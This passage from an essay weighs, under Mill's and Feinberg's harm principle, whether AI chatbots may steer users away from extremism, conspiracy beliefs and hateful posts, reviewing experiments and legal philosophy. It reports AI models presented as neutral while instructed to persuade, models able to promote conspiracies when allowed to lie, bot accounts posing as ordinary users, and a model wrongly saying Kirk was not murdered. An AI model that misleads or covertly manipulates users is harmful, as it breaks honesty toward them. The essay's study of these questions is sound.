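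They also thought that a misunderstanding, a badly timed message or the discovery that a supposed person was really a chatbot could permanently end someone's trust and willingness to seek help. So a mistaken offer can do much more harm than wasting two seconds. If a lonely man who has been confiding in a chatbot about his divorce suddenly sees an offer of help for extremists, he learns that a system has been assessing him as a possible terrorist, and he may stop confiding in anyone. Wording the same offer as help with anger or loneliness would be less insulting, but it would be dishonest if the service existed to change his politics and he had no way of knowing that.

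Taylor's question about alerts is still undecided, and the answer affects how light the offer is. An offer of a confidential conversation is not light if the user accepts it and then finds that it led to a police file. Telling users beforehand what could trigger an alert would be fairer, though it would put some of them off. Taylor said any decision would take into account the risk of provoking the user into something worse.

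There is also little evidence about what such an offer would achieve. Blasiak reports that chatbots have shown promise in encouraging people to seek mental health care, but that their use against extremism is largely untested. Existing online methods tend to involve a single contact, such as a click on an advert, without the continuing relationship that helps people change. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that ThroughLine's success might depend on its follow-up and the services it refers people to. More follow-up might make the service work better, but it would also make the offer less light-touch.

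Blasiak found no clear agreement among practitioners on the values a chatbot should represent, the steps it should follow or the point at which it should intervene. Some practitioners worried that systems built on norms from rich countries would impose those norms elsewhere. ISD wants companies to develop referrals "below the threshold of imminent harm", with independent evaluation and human involvement. Agreement about harm is weakest below that threshold.

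Blasiak would restrict these chatbots to low-risk, early-stage cases and have a human take over when the conversation becomes more serious. This is a sensible precaution, since a clumsy reply to someone close to an attack could be disastrous. But it assigns the chatbot to the users who give the least reason to expect violence, so under the harm principle it has the least justification for pressing them. It should tell these users what it is and who runs it, make the offer once, and drop the subject if they decline, unless they later say something that points to violence.

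## AI dialogues against conspiracy beliefs, and indirect harm

Several experiments show that a chatbot can weaken someone's belief in a conspiracy theory, though nobody has yet shown that one can talk someone out of violent extremism. Most people who believe a conspiracy theory will never attack anyone, so if preventing harm is the reason for arguing with them, the harm has to be indirect. This makes step 3 of the argument harder to defend, because a belief that looks harmless in one person may cause harm when a million people hold it.

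### Eight minutes with a debunking model

The first of these experiments appeared in Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the theory or a similar conversation about a neutral topic. Afterward, participants rated their confidence again. Because the model was given each participant's reasons, it could respond to those rather than argue against the theory in general.

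The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. In one experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the other by 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the controls. When the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, their average belief had not risen.

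Those are the figures as first published, and in 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about the paper. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had put extraneous rows into the public dataset. The main finding still seems to hold. The paper's data archive, *Data from* (2024), which the researchers corrected that September, puts 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

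Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which mattered. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version but by only 3.8 when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It fell by 11.6 points when the model was told to inform people instead of persuading them, and by 9.1 when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, a full conversation by 14.6, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. Most of these comparisons could easily have missed a difference of less than six or seven points, so disclosing the aim may make the conversation somewhat less effective. Still, people seem to have responded mainly to evidence.

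Evidence is scarce just after a shocking event. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults within two weeks of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and again about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered participants who held conspiratorial views of the event, 472 in the first case and 1,042 in the second. About half argued with one of Google's Gemini models, about a quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts, and the rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

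In the Trump experiment, the AI dialogue lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points more than the pet debate did (0.38 of a standard deviation). In the Kirk experiment, the difference was 7.5 points (0.37). The dialogue also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact list did, so facts that weren't tailored to participants' reasons had little effect. The effects are roughly half as large as those of 2024.

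The evidence on whether the effects lasted is mixed, and it concerns beliefs other than the one discussed with the model. Two months after the first experiment, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. People who had argued with the model then had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this incident. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had made no difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. General conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

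### Consent to a study

The experiments are a poor guide to unrequested use because all these people had agreed to take part in research. They had set aside the time, and a researcher had asked them to explain their views before the model replied. Someone who receives the same argument without asking for it, while checking train times with a chatbot, may end the chat.

In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the argument with the model, compared with three in the pet debate, which had about half as many participants. Costello and colleagues call getting people to engage with an AI about conspiracies "a substantial challenge", and Moonshot's search adverts in Canada led very few people into a conversation. An intervention may therefore have very little effect across a population even if it works well on everyone who completes it.

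The participants' consent was also more limited than it sounds. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told participants they would be talking to an AI but, as Costello and colleagues later acknowledged, described it as neutral when it had instructions to persuade. Agreeing to take part in a survey is also different from asking someone to change your mind. So the experiments show that a persuader can shift the beliefs of people who did not ask for that, at least once they have agreed to talk. A company would have no good reason to describe a persuasive AI as neutral, since announcing the aim to persuade seems to have made little difference.

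### Correcting a fact and changing a value

An unrequested debunking campaign would be an unrequested value-change programme, but correcting a factual belief is easier to defend than changing a value. A man who thinks the government staged a shooting would normally want to know if it had not, so evidence helps him by a standard he already accepts. A mountaineer who likes danger, by contrast, has made no claim that evidence could refute. If a chatbot told her how many climbers die on her route, she could believe the figure and go anyway without making a mistake.

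Having to stick to the facts also limits a persuader. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the researchers' instructions allowed lying, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies.

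This bears on the worry about a system that could talk a woman out of mountaineering on Monday and back into it on Tuesday. An operator who must stick to accurate evidence cannot persuade people equally well of either side when one is false. But the operator can still mislead by choosing which true things to mention, as Mitchell's honest politician did. The requirement limits persuasion even less on questions of value, where there may be accurate and persuasive things to say for either side.

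Arguments about facts can change people's values. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that debunking these theories also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who had begun with an unfavourable view. That seems a fair way to change an attitude, because someone who dislikes a group for something its members never did no longer has that reason after learning the truth.

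The spillover is harder to justify when the model has few facts to use. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when hardly anyone knew anything about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it had in conversations about older theories, and more on urging people to be cautious and use credible sources. It told one participant that dwelling on unfounded theories "disrespects the victims and their families". That is a moral appeal, and people disagree about how far to trust officials and large news organisations. The Kirk conversations raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with the pet debate. That is an improvement if the explanation was right, but Costello and colleagues point out that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

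There is also little evidence that appealing to people's values makes debunking more effective. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a fact-checking conversation on Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. One version was tailored to information and the other to the participants' values, and their effects did not differ significantly. An operator who wants to correct a false belief can probably do so just as well without appealing to people's values.

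### Mill on bad example and specific duties

A defender of a wider programme will reply that false beliefs can cause harm. Someone who thinks doctors are hiding vaccine deaths may refuse a vaccine. Someone who thinks a murdered child's parents are actors may harass them by phone at night. The El Paso attacker cited a conspiracy theory before he killed people. If such indirect harm counts, the harm principle may allow efforts to change many beliefs whose holders have hurt nobody.

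Mill answered this objection in chapter 4. He granted that no one is "an entirely isolated being", and that people who ruin themselves usually hurt those close to them and may corrupt others by example. But he argued that conduct loses its protection when it breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation". If a man drinks away money he owes, society may punish him for failing his creditors, though not for drinking. Mill would likewise punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but no one merely for being drunk. Conduct also loses its protection when it creates "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. He called vaguer damage "constructive injury" and thought society could bear it for the sake of freedom.

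On this test, the same belief can count quite differently depending on who holds it. A nurse on a cancer ward who refuses the measles vaccine because she believes its makers are hiding deaths is in much the same position as the drunken policeman. A retired man who lives alone and believes the same thing has broken no duty to anyone. A parent who refuses the vaccine for a child is not making a self-regarding choice, because the child bears most of the risk.

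Mill's answer to the worry about bad examples is less convincing here. He argued that if a habit really harms the person who has it, seeing it should do onlookers good on the whole, because they also see the painful results. But where nearly everyone else is immune, an unvaccinated child usually stays well, so refusal tends to look harmless to the neighbours. Mill was discussing conduct that wrongs nobody else, so he could have replied that vaccine refusal falls outside his argument, but that reply depends on how large the risk to others is.

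### Feinberg's tests and the arithmetic of measles

Feinberg's *Harm to Others* proposes that society judge risky conduct by weighing its risk against its value, both to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. The size of a risk depends on how probable and how grave the harm is, so a grave harm can justify a ban even when it is fairly unlikely. Driving to work and firing a rifle over a crowd might carry the same risk of killing someone, but only driving would be worth it. It is unclear whether putting people at risk already harms them, though Joseph Bowen observes that theorising about risk would be easier if it did. Feinberg's test works either way, because it does not require an injured victim.

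The test works poorly when harm arises only because many people do the same thing. One driver's exhaust poses almost no risk, but the exhaust from a city full of cars can put many people in hospital. Feinberg called these accumulative harms. He thought lawmakers had to consider the total pollution, work out how much the air could absorb before people suffered, and divide permission to pollute fairly up to that limit.

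Suppose, for example, that one case of measles infects 15 other people when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each case infects 15 × (1 − *p*) others. Outbreaks die out if that number is below 1, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. Above that level, an outbreak that starts with one case averages 1 ÷ (1 − 15 × (1 − *p*)) cases, counting the first.

| Share of people immune | New infections from each case | Average outbreak after one case arrives |
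| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.75 | 4 cases |
| 94% | 0.90 | 10 cases |
| 93.3% | 1.00 | The threshold |
| 90% | 1.50 | Can spread through the population |

In a town of 100,000 people where 95% are immune, one more vaccine refusal raises the average measles outbreak from 4 cases to about 4.0024, assuming that the vaccine always works and that everyone mixes evenly. That is one extra infection for roughly every 400 times somebody brings measles into town. A thousand refusals raise the average to 10 cases, and another thousand take the town below the herd immunity threshold. In reality, people who refuse vaccines often live near each other and send their children to the same schools, so a single refusal can matter much more.

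Up to about 7% of the town can lack immunity before measles spreads freely. Babies too young for the vaccine and people whose illnesses rule it out use up part of that allowance. On Feinberg's approach, society would divide the rest fairly, and it is hard to see why a healthy adult with a theory about vaccine makers should have priority over a child with leukaemia. This is a good argument for mandatory vaccination, which does not require anyone to give up a belief. A hospital can insist that its nurses have the vaccine and let them think what they like about the manufacturer, much as disengagement leaves an extremist's worldview in place.

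In the second of the *Just the Facts* experiments, 23.1% of the believers who argued with the model moved from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the controls. Suppose an operator holds 1,000 such conversations in the town with people who refused the vaccine because of a conspiracy theory, and one in ten of those who change sides because of the conversation then gets vaccinated. (The one-in-ten rate is invented, since the experiment did not measure vaccination.) The resulting 22 or so vaccinations would prevent one infection for about every 19 times measles arrives if 95% of the town is immune, or one for about every three times if 94% is immune.

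The same conversations about the same belief are therefore worth about six times as much in the second town. This public benefit is modest but real, and takes only a few minutes of each person's time. It justifies an open campaign where immunity is falling, but not much more. Feinberg's test gives great weight to valuable conduct, and the freedom to hold and discuss opinions is worth far more to people than the freedom to skip a vaccine. Interfering with someone's opinion therefore requires a larger risk than interfering with their refusal to be vaccinated.

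### Harm through other people's choices

Measles spreads without anyone deciding to spread it, whereas harassment requires a second person who chooses to do it. Dennis Baker, in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, calls conduct a remote harm when its only harm is that it encourages someone else, acting independently, to commit a harmful crime. Baker gives the example of a beggar who sits quietly on a pavement and, on one theory of policing, signals to criminals that nobody is watching the area. The law then punishes the beggar to deter the criminals, which Baker objects to.

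In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), which builds on von Hirsch's essay *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), the legal theorists A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch argue that an adult who freely decides to commit a crime is responsible for it, and that it is ordinarily unfair to hold someone else responsible merely because his conduct came first. The exception is a person who involved himself in the later choice, for instance by urging or endorsing it. If a man tells his friends that a murdered child's parents are actors, and one of them starts making threatening calls, the friend is responsible for the calls. If the man also gives out the parents' phone number and says they deserve to suffer, he shares the responsibility.

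Mill drew a similar line. He thought a newspaper should be left alone if it said that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone who said it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The accusation, which resembles a conspiracy theory, is the same in both cases, but saying it to the mob could lead much more directly to an attack.

These rules are about blame, and the operator of a debunking chatbot may reply that the chatbot blames no one. Duff and Marshall (2015) deny that we must choose between a harm principle that permits interfering with harmful conduct and one that permits interfering when doing so would prevent harm. The second could allow an operator to argue with the man who only talks, if this would spare the parents the calls. Fairness to him is then less of an obstacle, but the operator still has to show that the conversations would prevent harm.

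Long chains make that difficult, because each step multiplies the probability by another fraction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one believer in 1,000 passes the theory to a person who is inclined to harass the parents, and that one in 100 of those people does so. If the model persuades one believer in five, it takes half a million conversations to prevent one case of harassment. A programme on that scale would mostly change the minds of people who had nothing to do with any harassment.

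The one direct test of such a chain found no effect. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the Kirk experiment how justified they thought political violence and intimidation were. The average answer was 12.1 out of 100 among people who had argued with the model and 12.0 among those who had debated cats versus dogs, although belief in a conspiracy had fallen several points more in the first group. Support for violence was so low at the start that it had little room to fall, so the result does not show that conspiracy beliefs are irrelevant to violence. But it does not support a programme that promises to reduce violence by reducing the number of believers.

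Almost any belief can be connected to some injury through enough intermediate steps. Someone could say that doubting the moon landings weakens trust in science, that this weakens trust in doctors, and that children die as a result. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, noted that the dilemma of enforcing morality does not arise if one assumes that all immoral conduct is socially harmful. The harm principle would then rule out very little. For the principle to remain a real limit, an operator should have to name the act that the belief leads to, identify the people it would hurt, and give some evidence of how often this happens. The vaccine theory can meet this test in a town where immunity is falling. A theory about a murdered child's parents meets it when people have begun to contact the family. Doubt about the moon landings fails because the operator cannot name an act that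 it leads to.

### Sunstein and Vermeule's proposal

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, proposed the best-known plan for governments to counter such beliefs in *Conspiracy Theories* (2009). They limited it to theories that are false and harmful, and admitted that some conspiracy theories have proved true. They argued that committed believers usually hold their views because they belong to isolated groups where they hear little information, most of it wrong, and not because they are irrational. Within these groups, an official denial looks like further proof of the plot. Sunstein and Vermeule therefore proposed "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents or their allies would join the groups, online or in person, and raise doubts about the theory. The agents could be open about who they were, or take part anonymously or under false identities.

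The journalist Glenn Greenwald attacked the plan in 2010 as covert government propaganda. The same year, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argued in *Is Infiltration of "Extremist Groups" Justified?* that it conflicts with the values of an open society and that its case for dismissing conspiracy theories is unsound. Sunstein and Vermeule recognised a practical objection. Officials who secretly enter a group to change its members' minds are conspiring against it, and if the members find out, they will have better evidence of a plot than before.

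The open version resembles Mill's missionaries, although Mill would have been warier of a government than of a church. The secret version uses unfair means, which only preventing serious harm could excuse. Police may reasonably hide their identity from people planning a bombing. But in a group that believes the government concealed what it knew about a terrorist attack, most members only talk, and any violence depends on what one of them might later decide to do. Such a remote harm doesn't justify sending in officials under false names to influence everyone else.

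The experiments also weaken the case for secrecy. Costello and colleagues list Sunstein and Vermeule among the writers who assumed that brief counterevidence could not change such beliefs for long. Yet people who knew that the AI was trying to change their minds still changed them, and Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the effect also holds when participants think the AI is human. Even among people who said that most of their friends and family shared the theory, a conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control. The participants were survey respondents, and members of a closed and suspicious group might well react differently. But a government that wanted to deceive such a group would first have to show that openly telling its members the truth had failed.

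## Unrequested replies to hateful posts, and cultural harm

Counterspeech, which means replying in public to hateful posts, is more open than sending agents into people's groups, because anyone can read the reply and answer it. But the posters did not ask for replies, so an organised campaign to change their minds this way is still an unrequested value-change programme. Supporters of counterspeech want to protect the people whom the posts attack. Many also want to stop contempt for those people from becoming normal, which they regard as a harm in itself. If they are right, step 3 of the argument covers fewer values than it seems to, because many values that lead to no violence are still harmful.

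### Replies written by people

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, tested replies on 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Within a day of the post, an account run by the researchers replied with an appeal to empathy (for instance, saying how much such language hurts African Americans), a warning that the user's friends and family could see the post, or a joke picture of an animal telling the user to stop tweeting. A control group received no reply.

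Users who received the empathetic reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the post than users in the control group, and they sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the deletion result falls just short of the usual standard of significance, and the tweet result falls further short. Warnings and jokes had no consistent effect.

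The empathetic reply also seems to have made people tweet less overall. They sent about 92 fewer tweets, roughly 70 others for each xenophobic one prevented. This estimate is as uncertain as the others, but if it is right, the campaign had a considerable drawback. The other tweets may have been harmless, and under the harm principle only preventing the xenophobic ones counts in the campaign's favour.

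A second experiment confirmed the effect on deletion. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) studied 2,102 senders of xenophobic tweets in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*. Replies that asked the sender to see the tweet from the target's side raised the deletion rate from 5.1% to 8.7%, or one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The tweets also averaged 0.9 likes instead of 2.0, partly because deleted tweets were counted as having none. The share of the senders' tweets that were xenophobic did not fall significantly in the following month. Of the 418 answers to the replies, 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the replying account, and 13 were apologetic.

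Someone may delete an insulting tweet because a stranger embarrassed him, yet still believe every word of it. Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what people expressed, not their private attitudes. This distinction hardly matters for the harm principle, since deleting the tweet spares the people it attacked whether or not the person who wrote it changed his mind. The result resembles disengagement from extremism, in which people stop taking part but may keep their beliefs.

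The replies involved some deception. The accounts showed distant figures seen from behind, and the researchers bought each account about 900 followers. In one set of messages, an invented account holder told senders that an Asian-American friend or colleague had received tweets like theirs and that it hurt every time. If unfair means are acceptable only to prevent serious harm, a rude tweet with two likes will rarely justify them. A charity could also send much the same message under a real name.

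### Replies written by language models

People who write counterspeech have to read a great deal of abuse, and there is far more of it than they can answer. Language models don't have these limits, and they can also tailor each reply to the post. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, compared tailored replies with stock ones on 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter). Four groups received a reply that was either stock or written by Meta's Llama 3 for their particular post, and that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. A fifth group received no reply.

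The stock warnings did best, reducing hateful posts over the next two weeks by about one per person, compared with an average of nine in the control group. The AI-written replies produced no significant improvement on any measure, and the empathetic ones made users 2.9 points less likely to delete the post.

The backfire in the title comes mostly from comparing AI replies with stock ones. Tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than stock warnings, and tailored empathy led to more toxic language than stock empathy. When AI replies are compared with no reply, the only significant sign of harm is a lower deletion rate. There were twelve comparisons with no reply, so one such result could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that AI tailoring did not help, but weak evidence that it made people worse.

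Hangartner and colleagues found that empathy worked and warnings did not, whereas Bär and colleagues, using stock messages modelled on those in the earlier study, found the opposite. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile between the two studies. Alternatively, the effects of any single reply may be so small that chance determines which strategy appears to work.

Bär and colleagues argued that users had consented to public replies by accepting the platform's terms of service. They told the users about the experiment afterwards, and 15 opted out. Accepting those terms means agreeing to hear from strangers, but it is hard to call that consent to an experiment on one's behaviour, especially when the accounts sending the replies posted about sunsets to look like ordinary users.

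In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked permission first. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, they invited users to talk to a chatbot if moderators had removed their comments and a classifier had rated those comments as toxic. About 12%, or 893 people, agreed. Many conversations went surprisingly well. About a fifth included some self-reflection, and one lonely user explained that rejection online made it easy to answer with pent-up anger. About a fifth included hostility, and one participant told the chatbot that it would end up "controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech".

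Over the next month, the people who had talked to the chatbot were no less toxic than a control group who had agreed to talk but never got the chance. People with a more toxic record were also more likely to have hostile conversations with the chatbot. These results are much weaker than those for conspiracy beliefs, probably because there was seldom a factual mistake to correct. Many participants already knew that their comments were toxic and either did not care or thought the other person deserved it.

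Better tailored replies might help, but the evidence is indirect. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested replies that a model wrote using the surrounding conversation and sometimes ten of the user's earlier posts. Crowdsourced raters found a few of these versions more persuasive than generic replies and several others worse. The raters had not written the toxic comments themselves, and it is much easier to convince an onlooker that a rebuke is good than to persuade the person being rebuked. Drawing on ten old posts also shows the user that someone has been going through their history.

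Adverts have produced a clearer result than replies. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with hatred of other ethnic groups. Over 20 weeks, the researchers aimed short videos by Nigerian celebrities at about half of them. Hateful posts fell by 2.5% across that half, or by an estimated 5.5% among the users the adverts reached, and most of the reduction lasted another four months. Total posting also fell by 4.6%. The reduction in hateful posts was significant among users who had previously posted relatively few of them, but not among those who had posted the most.

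*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey and Fessler, 2026) found a similar pattern in Reddit communities devoted to hate. Newcomers who used hate speech were less likely to keep posting there if someone challenged them. Hickey and Fessler suspect that these people were only toying with the beliefs. Abusive challenges made further hostility in the same discussion more likely.

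Replies to hateful posts sometimes get a post removed but have little proven effect on what people do next. Mill permits unrequested persuasion, so an honest reply is allowed without proof that it works. A campaign justified by preventing harm does need some proof, and these experiments mainly measured the posters' behaviour. None surveyed the people under attack about whether seeing a stranger object had helped, although a reply could help them without changing the poster.

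### Harm done through the culture

Defenders of wider programmes say that values which look harmless in one person can damage other people's lives once they are common. For example, a woman who applies for a job depends on what the interviewer thinks of women, and his views come partly from the people he has listened to.

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, gave the conservative version of this argument in *The Enforcement of Morals*, a 1959 lecture. An official committee had recommended that England stop prosecuting men for homosexual acts in private. Devlin replied that shared moral ideas hold a society together just as its government does, and that the law may defend them as it defends the state against treason. He granted that one man who gets drunk at home threatens nobody, but asked what sort of society there would be if a quarter or half of the population got drunk every night. If he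 was right, hardly any value affects only the person who holds it, because its spread might weaken bonds that everyone depends on.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). Hart agreed that no society could last without some shared morality, such as rules against violence. But Devlin had offered no evidence that private departures from accepted sexual morality make societies collapse, and Hart compared the idea to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. Devlin could do without evidence only by defining a society as its current morality, so that any change in that morality would count as the society's destruction. England legalised most private sex between men in 1967, and its society has not collapsed.

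Unlike Devlin, feminist critics of pornography identified the people who suffer. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography teaches men to see women as inferior and leads some of them to violence. *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) quotes her claim that such materials "change attitudes and impel behaviors" to an extent that nothing else does. Indianapolis adopted a version of an anti-pornography ordinance she had proposed, but a federal court struck it down in 1985. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that pornography harms women but held that this harm only demonstrated its power as speech, which the American constitution protects.

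The philosopher Rae Langton tried to show that speech can itself be the harm. *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) starts from the fact that people do things by speaking, as an umpire does by calling a player out. If men treat pornography as an authority on sex, it may lower women's standing in the same direct way. It may also silence them, because a man who has learned from it that women who say "no" don't mean it will not recognise a woman's refusal as a refusal. This is a serious harm to a particular woman, distinct from offence or disgust. Langton acknowledged that whether pornography has that much authority is partly a question of fact.

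Jeremy Waldron applied a similar idea to racial and religious hatred in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He imagines a Muslim man out walking with his two young children in New Jersey when they come to a sign telling people not to serve Muslims, speak to them or let them in. The children ask what it means. Waldron is concerned with the sign's attack on what he calls assurance, rather than with hurt feelings. Assurance is people's confidence, as they go about their daily lives, that others will treat them as members of society in good standing. Other bigots also learn from the sign that they are not alone. One sign may do little, but Waldron compares hate speech to pollution, such as the exhaust from a city's cars, because the harm accumulates.

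This is a powerful objection to step 3. People plainly have an interest in being able to take a job or walk through a park without expecting rejection, and if they have a right to equal standing, those who destroy their assurance wrong them. This would then meet Feinberg's definition of harm, even without violence. Assurance also explains why a public reply might be worthwhile even if it never persuades the poster, since the family who read it learn that somebody else objects.

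But Waldron's argument concerns what people display in public. A man who despises Muslims but serves them politely and keeps his opinion to himself leaves their assurance intact. MacKinnon and Langton also focused on making and distributing pornography. These arguments support answering a hateful post much better than they support a chatbot that detects contempt in a private conversation and tries to correct it. The interviewer is a harder case, because he may turn women down without saying why. The harm still lies in how he treats the applicants, though, and an employer can reduce it by having someone else check his decisions.

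### When every side claims harm

Arguments of this kind can undermine the harm principle by making it too easy to satisfy. Harcourt's first example is Chicago, where fourteen neighbourhoods voted in November 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores. Earlier temperance campaigners had condemned drinking as immoral, but the mayor now talked about home values, children and the elderly. New York's mayor justified arrests for graffiti by saying that disorder leads to murder, and officials who wanted to close gay bathhouses cited AIDS. Reformers on the other side, who had once called marijuana use a victimless crime, began to talk about the harms of the war on drugs.

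Harcourt reads Mill, Hart and Feinberg as treating harm as a threshold that conduct had to reach before the law could restrict it. Whether the law should then restrict it was open to further argument. Once people can make a serious claim of harm about almost any conduct, the threshold protects almost nothing. The dispute moves to which harms are worse, and the harm principle doesn't settle that. Feinberg acknowledged this when he wrote that a legislator who has to compare conflicting interests must rely on "his own fallible judgment".

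Cultural harm is particularly easy for opposing sides to claim. A father may say that lingerie adverts shape the norms his daughters have to grow up with, while a neighbour says the same about the sermons on modesty at the father's mosque or church. A company that posted ten million AI-written counterspeech replies a day would also be shaping everyone's norms, and people who disliked the results could call that a cultural harm.

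A stricter standard of harm would avoid some of this by requiring identifiable victims and evidence of cause. A similar standard separates the vaccine theory from doubts about the moon landings. Devlin's argument fails the stricter one because its only victim is society as a whole and he had no evidence of collapse. The father and his neighbour probably fail it too, unless one of them can point to somebody whose life the adverts or sermons have damaged. Waldron's sign meets it easily, and ethnic hatred online meets it in at least some places. Jahani and colleagues cite research connecting such hatred to attacks on refugees in Germany and ethnic persecution in Myanmar.

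The stricter test restores the threshold, but it would not have settled most of Harcourt's disputes. Men were dying of AIDS, and doctors knew how the virus spread. Some Chicago residents could no doubt describe what happened outside a particular bar at closing time. Even with real victims and real evidence, people still have to decide whether closing a bar or a bathhouse is a proportionate response.

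MacKinnon would have objected for a different reason. She argued that the harm of pornography is hard to see because pornography is everywhere, so nobody can compare today's women with women in an otherwise identical society that has none. A test that demands proof therefore catches harms that are easy to measure and misses the most pervasive ones. This seems to me a real drawback, but a limited one if the test applies only to compulsion and to unfair or overpowering influence. A campaigner who cannot yet prove that pornography lowers women's standing may still argue publicly that it does and try to persuade the men who watch it.

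Harcourt sees some possible benefits in the collapse of the harm principle. Admitting that most human activities probably involve some harm might force people to discuss the values behind their claims, and it might lead to more careful remedies than broad prohibitions. An honest reply to a hateful post is one such remedy, and it imposes so little on the poster that even a modest harm could justify it.

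### Equal citizenship in place of harm

Corey Brettschneider's view in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2012) makes much of this dispute unnecessary. A democracy protects a racist's freedom to speak because it regards all citizens as free and equal. Racism denies that idea, so the democracy should openly say that racism is wrong. The racist's opposition to equal citizenship is enough reason for the state to try to change his mind, even without proof that he has harmed anyone.

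Brettschneider limits both how the state may try to change people's views and which views it may try to change. The state may make speeches, teach, put up memorials and decide which groups to subsidise, but it may not punish people for their opinions or force them to change. It may argue only against views that conflict with free and equal citizenship. The line between persuasion and pressure is less clear than this suggests. Brettschneider would deny tax privileges to groups that discriminate, and a small charity that depends on those privileges might feel pressured rather than persuaded. A ban on coercion also does little to stop a system that changes people's views through flattery, which is close to Fox's worry about non-rational persuasion.

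If Brettschneider is right, step 2 of the argument is false, because something other than preventing violence can justify an unrequested programme. But his reason covers only some disfavoured values. Mountaineers, supporters of assisted dying, and people who think paid work is a waste of life don't deny that other citizens are their equals. Other cases are less clear, such as a church that ordains only men. Its members may regard women as equal citizens who have a different religious role, and officials would have to decide whether to believe them.

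Other followers of the philosopher John Rawls would act only when liberal institutions are in danger. Rawls thought a liberal society has to contain doctrines that reject democratic freedoms, as it would a disease. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* distinguishes two ways to do this. Jonathan Quong would allow coercion, including limits on hate speech and on parents' choice of school. Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti prefer what they call soft containment, in which ordinary citizens press relatives, friends and colleagues who hold such views to change their minds.

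Badano and Nuti think the success of right-wing populism makes this a duty and permits rhetoric that would normally be disrespectful. In their view, a citizen may describe a colleague's opinion with a label that most people find shameful, hoping he will reconsider it. Mill condemned branding opponents in this way. It is dangerous because many people vote for populist parties over contested views about immigration that need not be hateful.

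Like Devlin's, the argument defends a society's shared commitments against people who might dissolve them, but it specifies which commitments matter and requires a serious threat to them. Rawls set that requirement very high, allowing restrictions on political speech only in a constitutional crisis. The article on containment adds that merely coming across hateful views does not put a society in danger. To establish such a danger, someone would have to show, in a way that did not just reflect their own politics, that the views had already won wide support.

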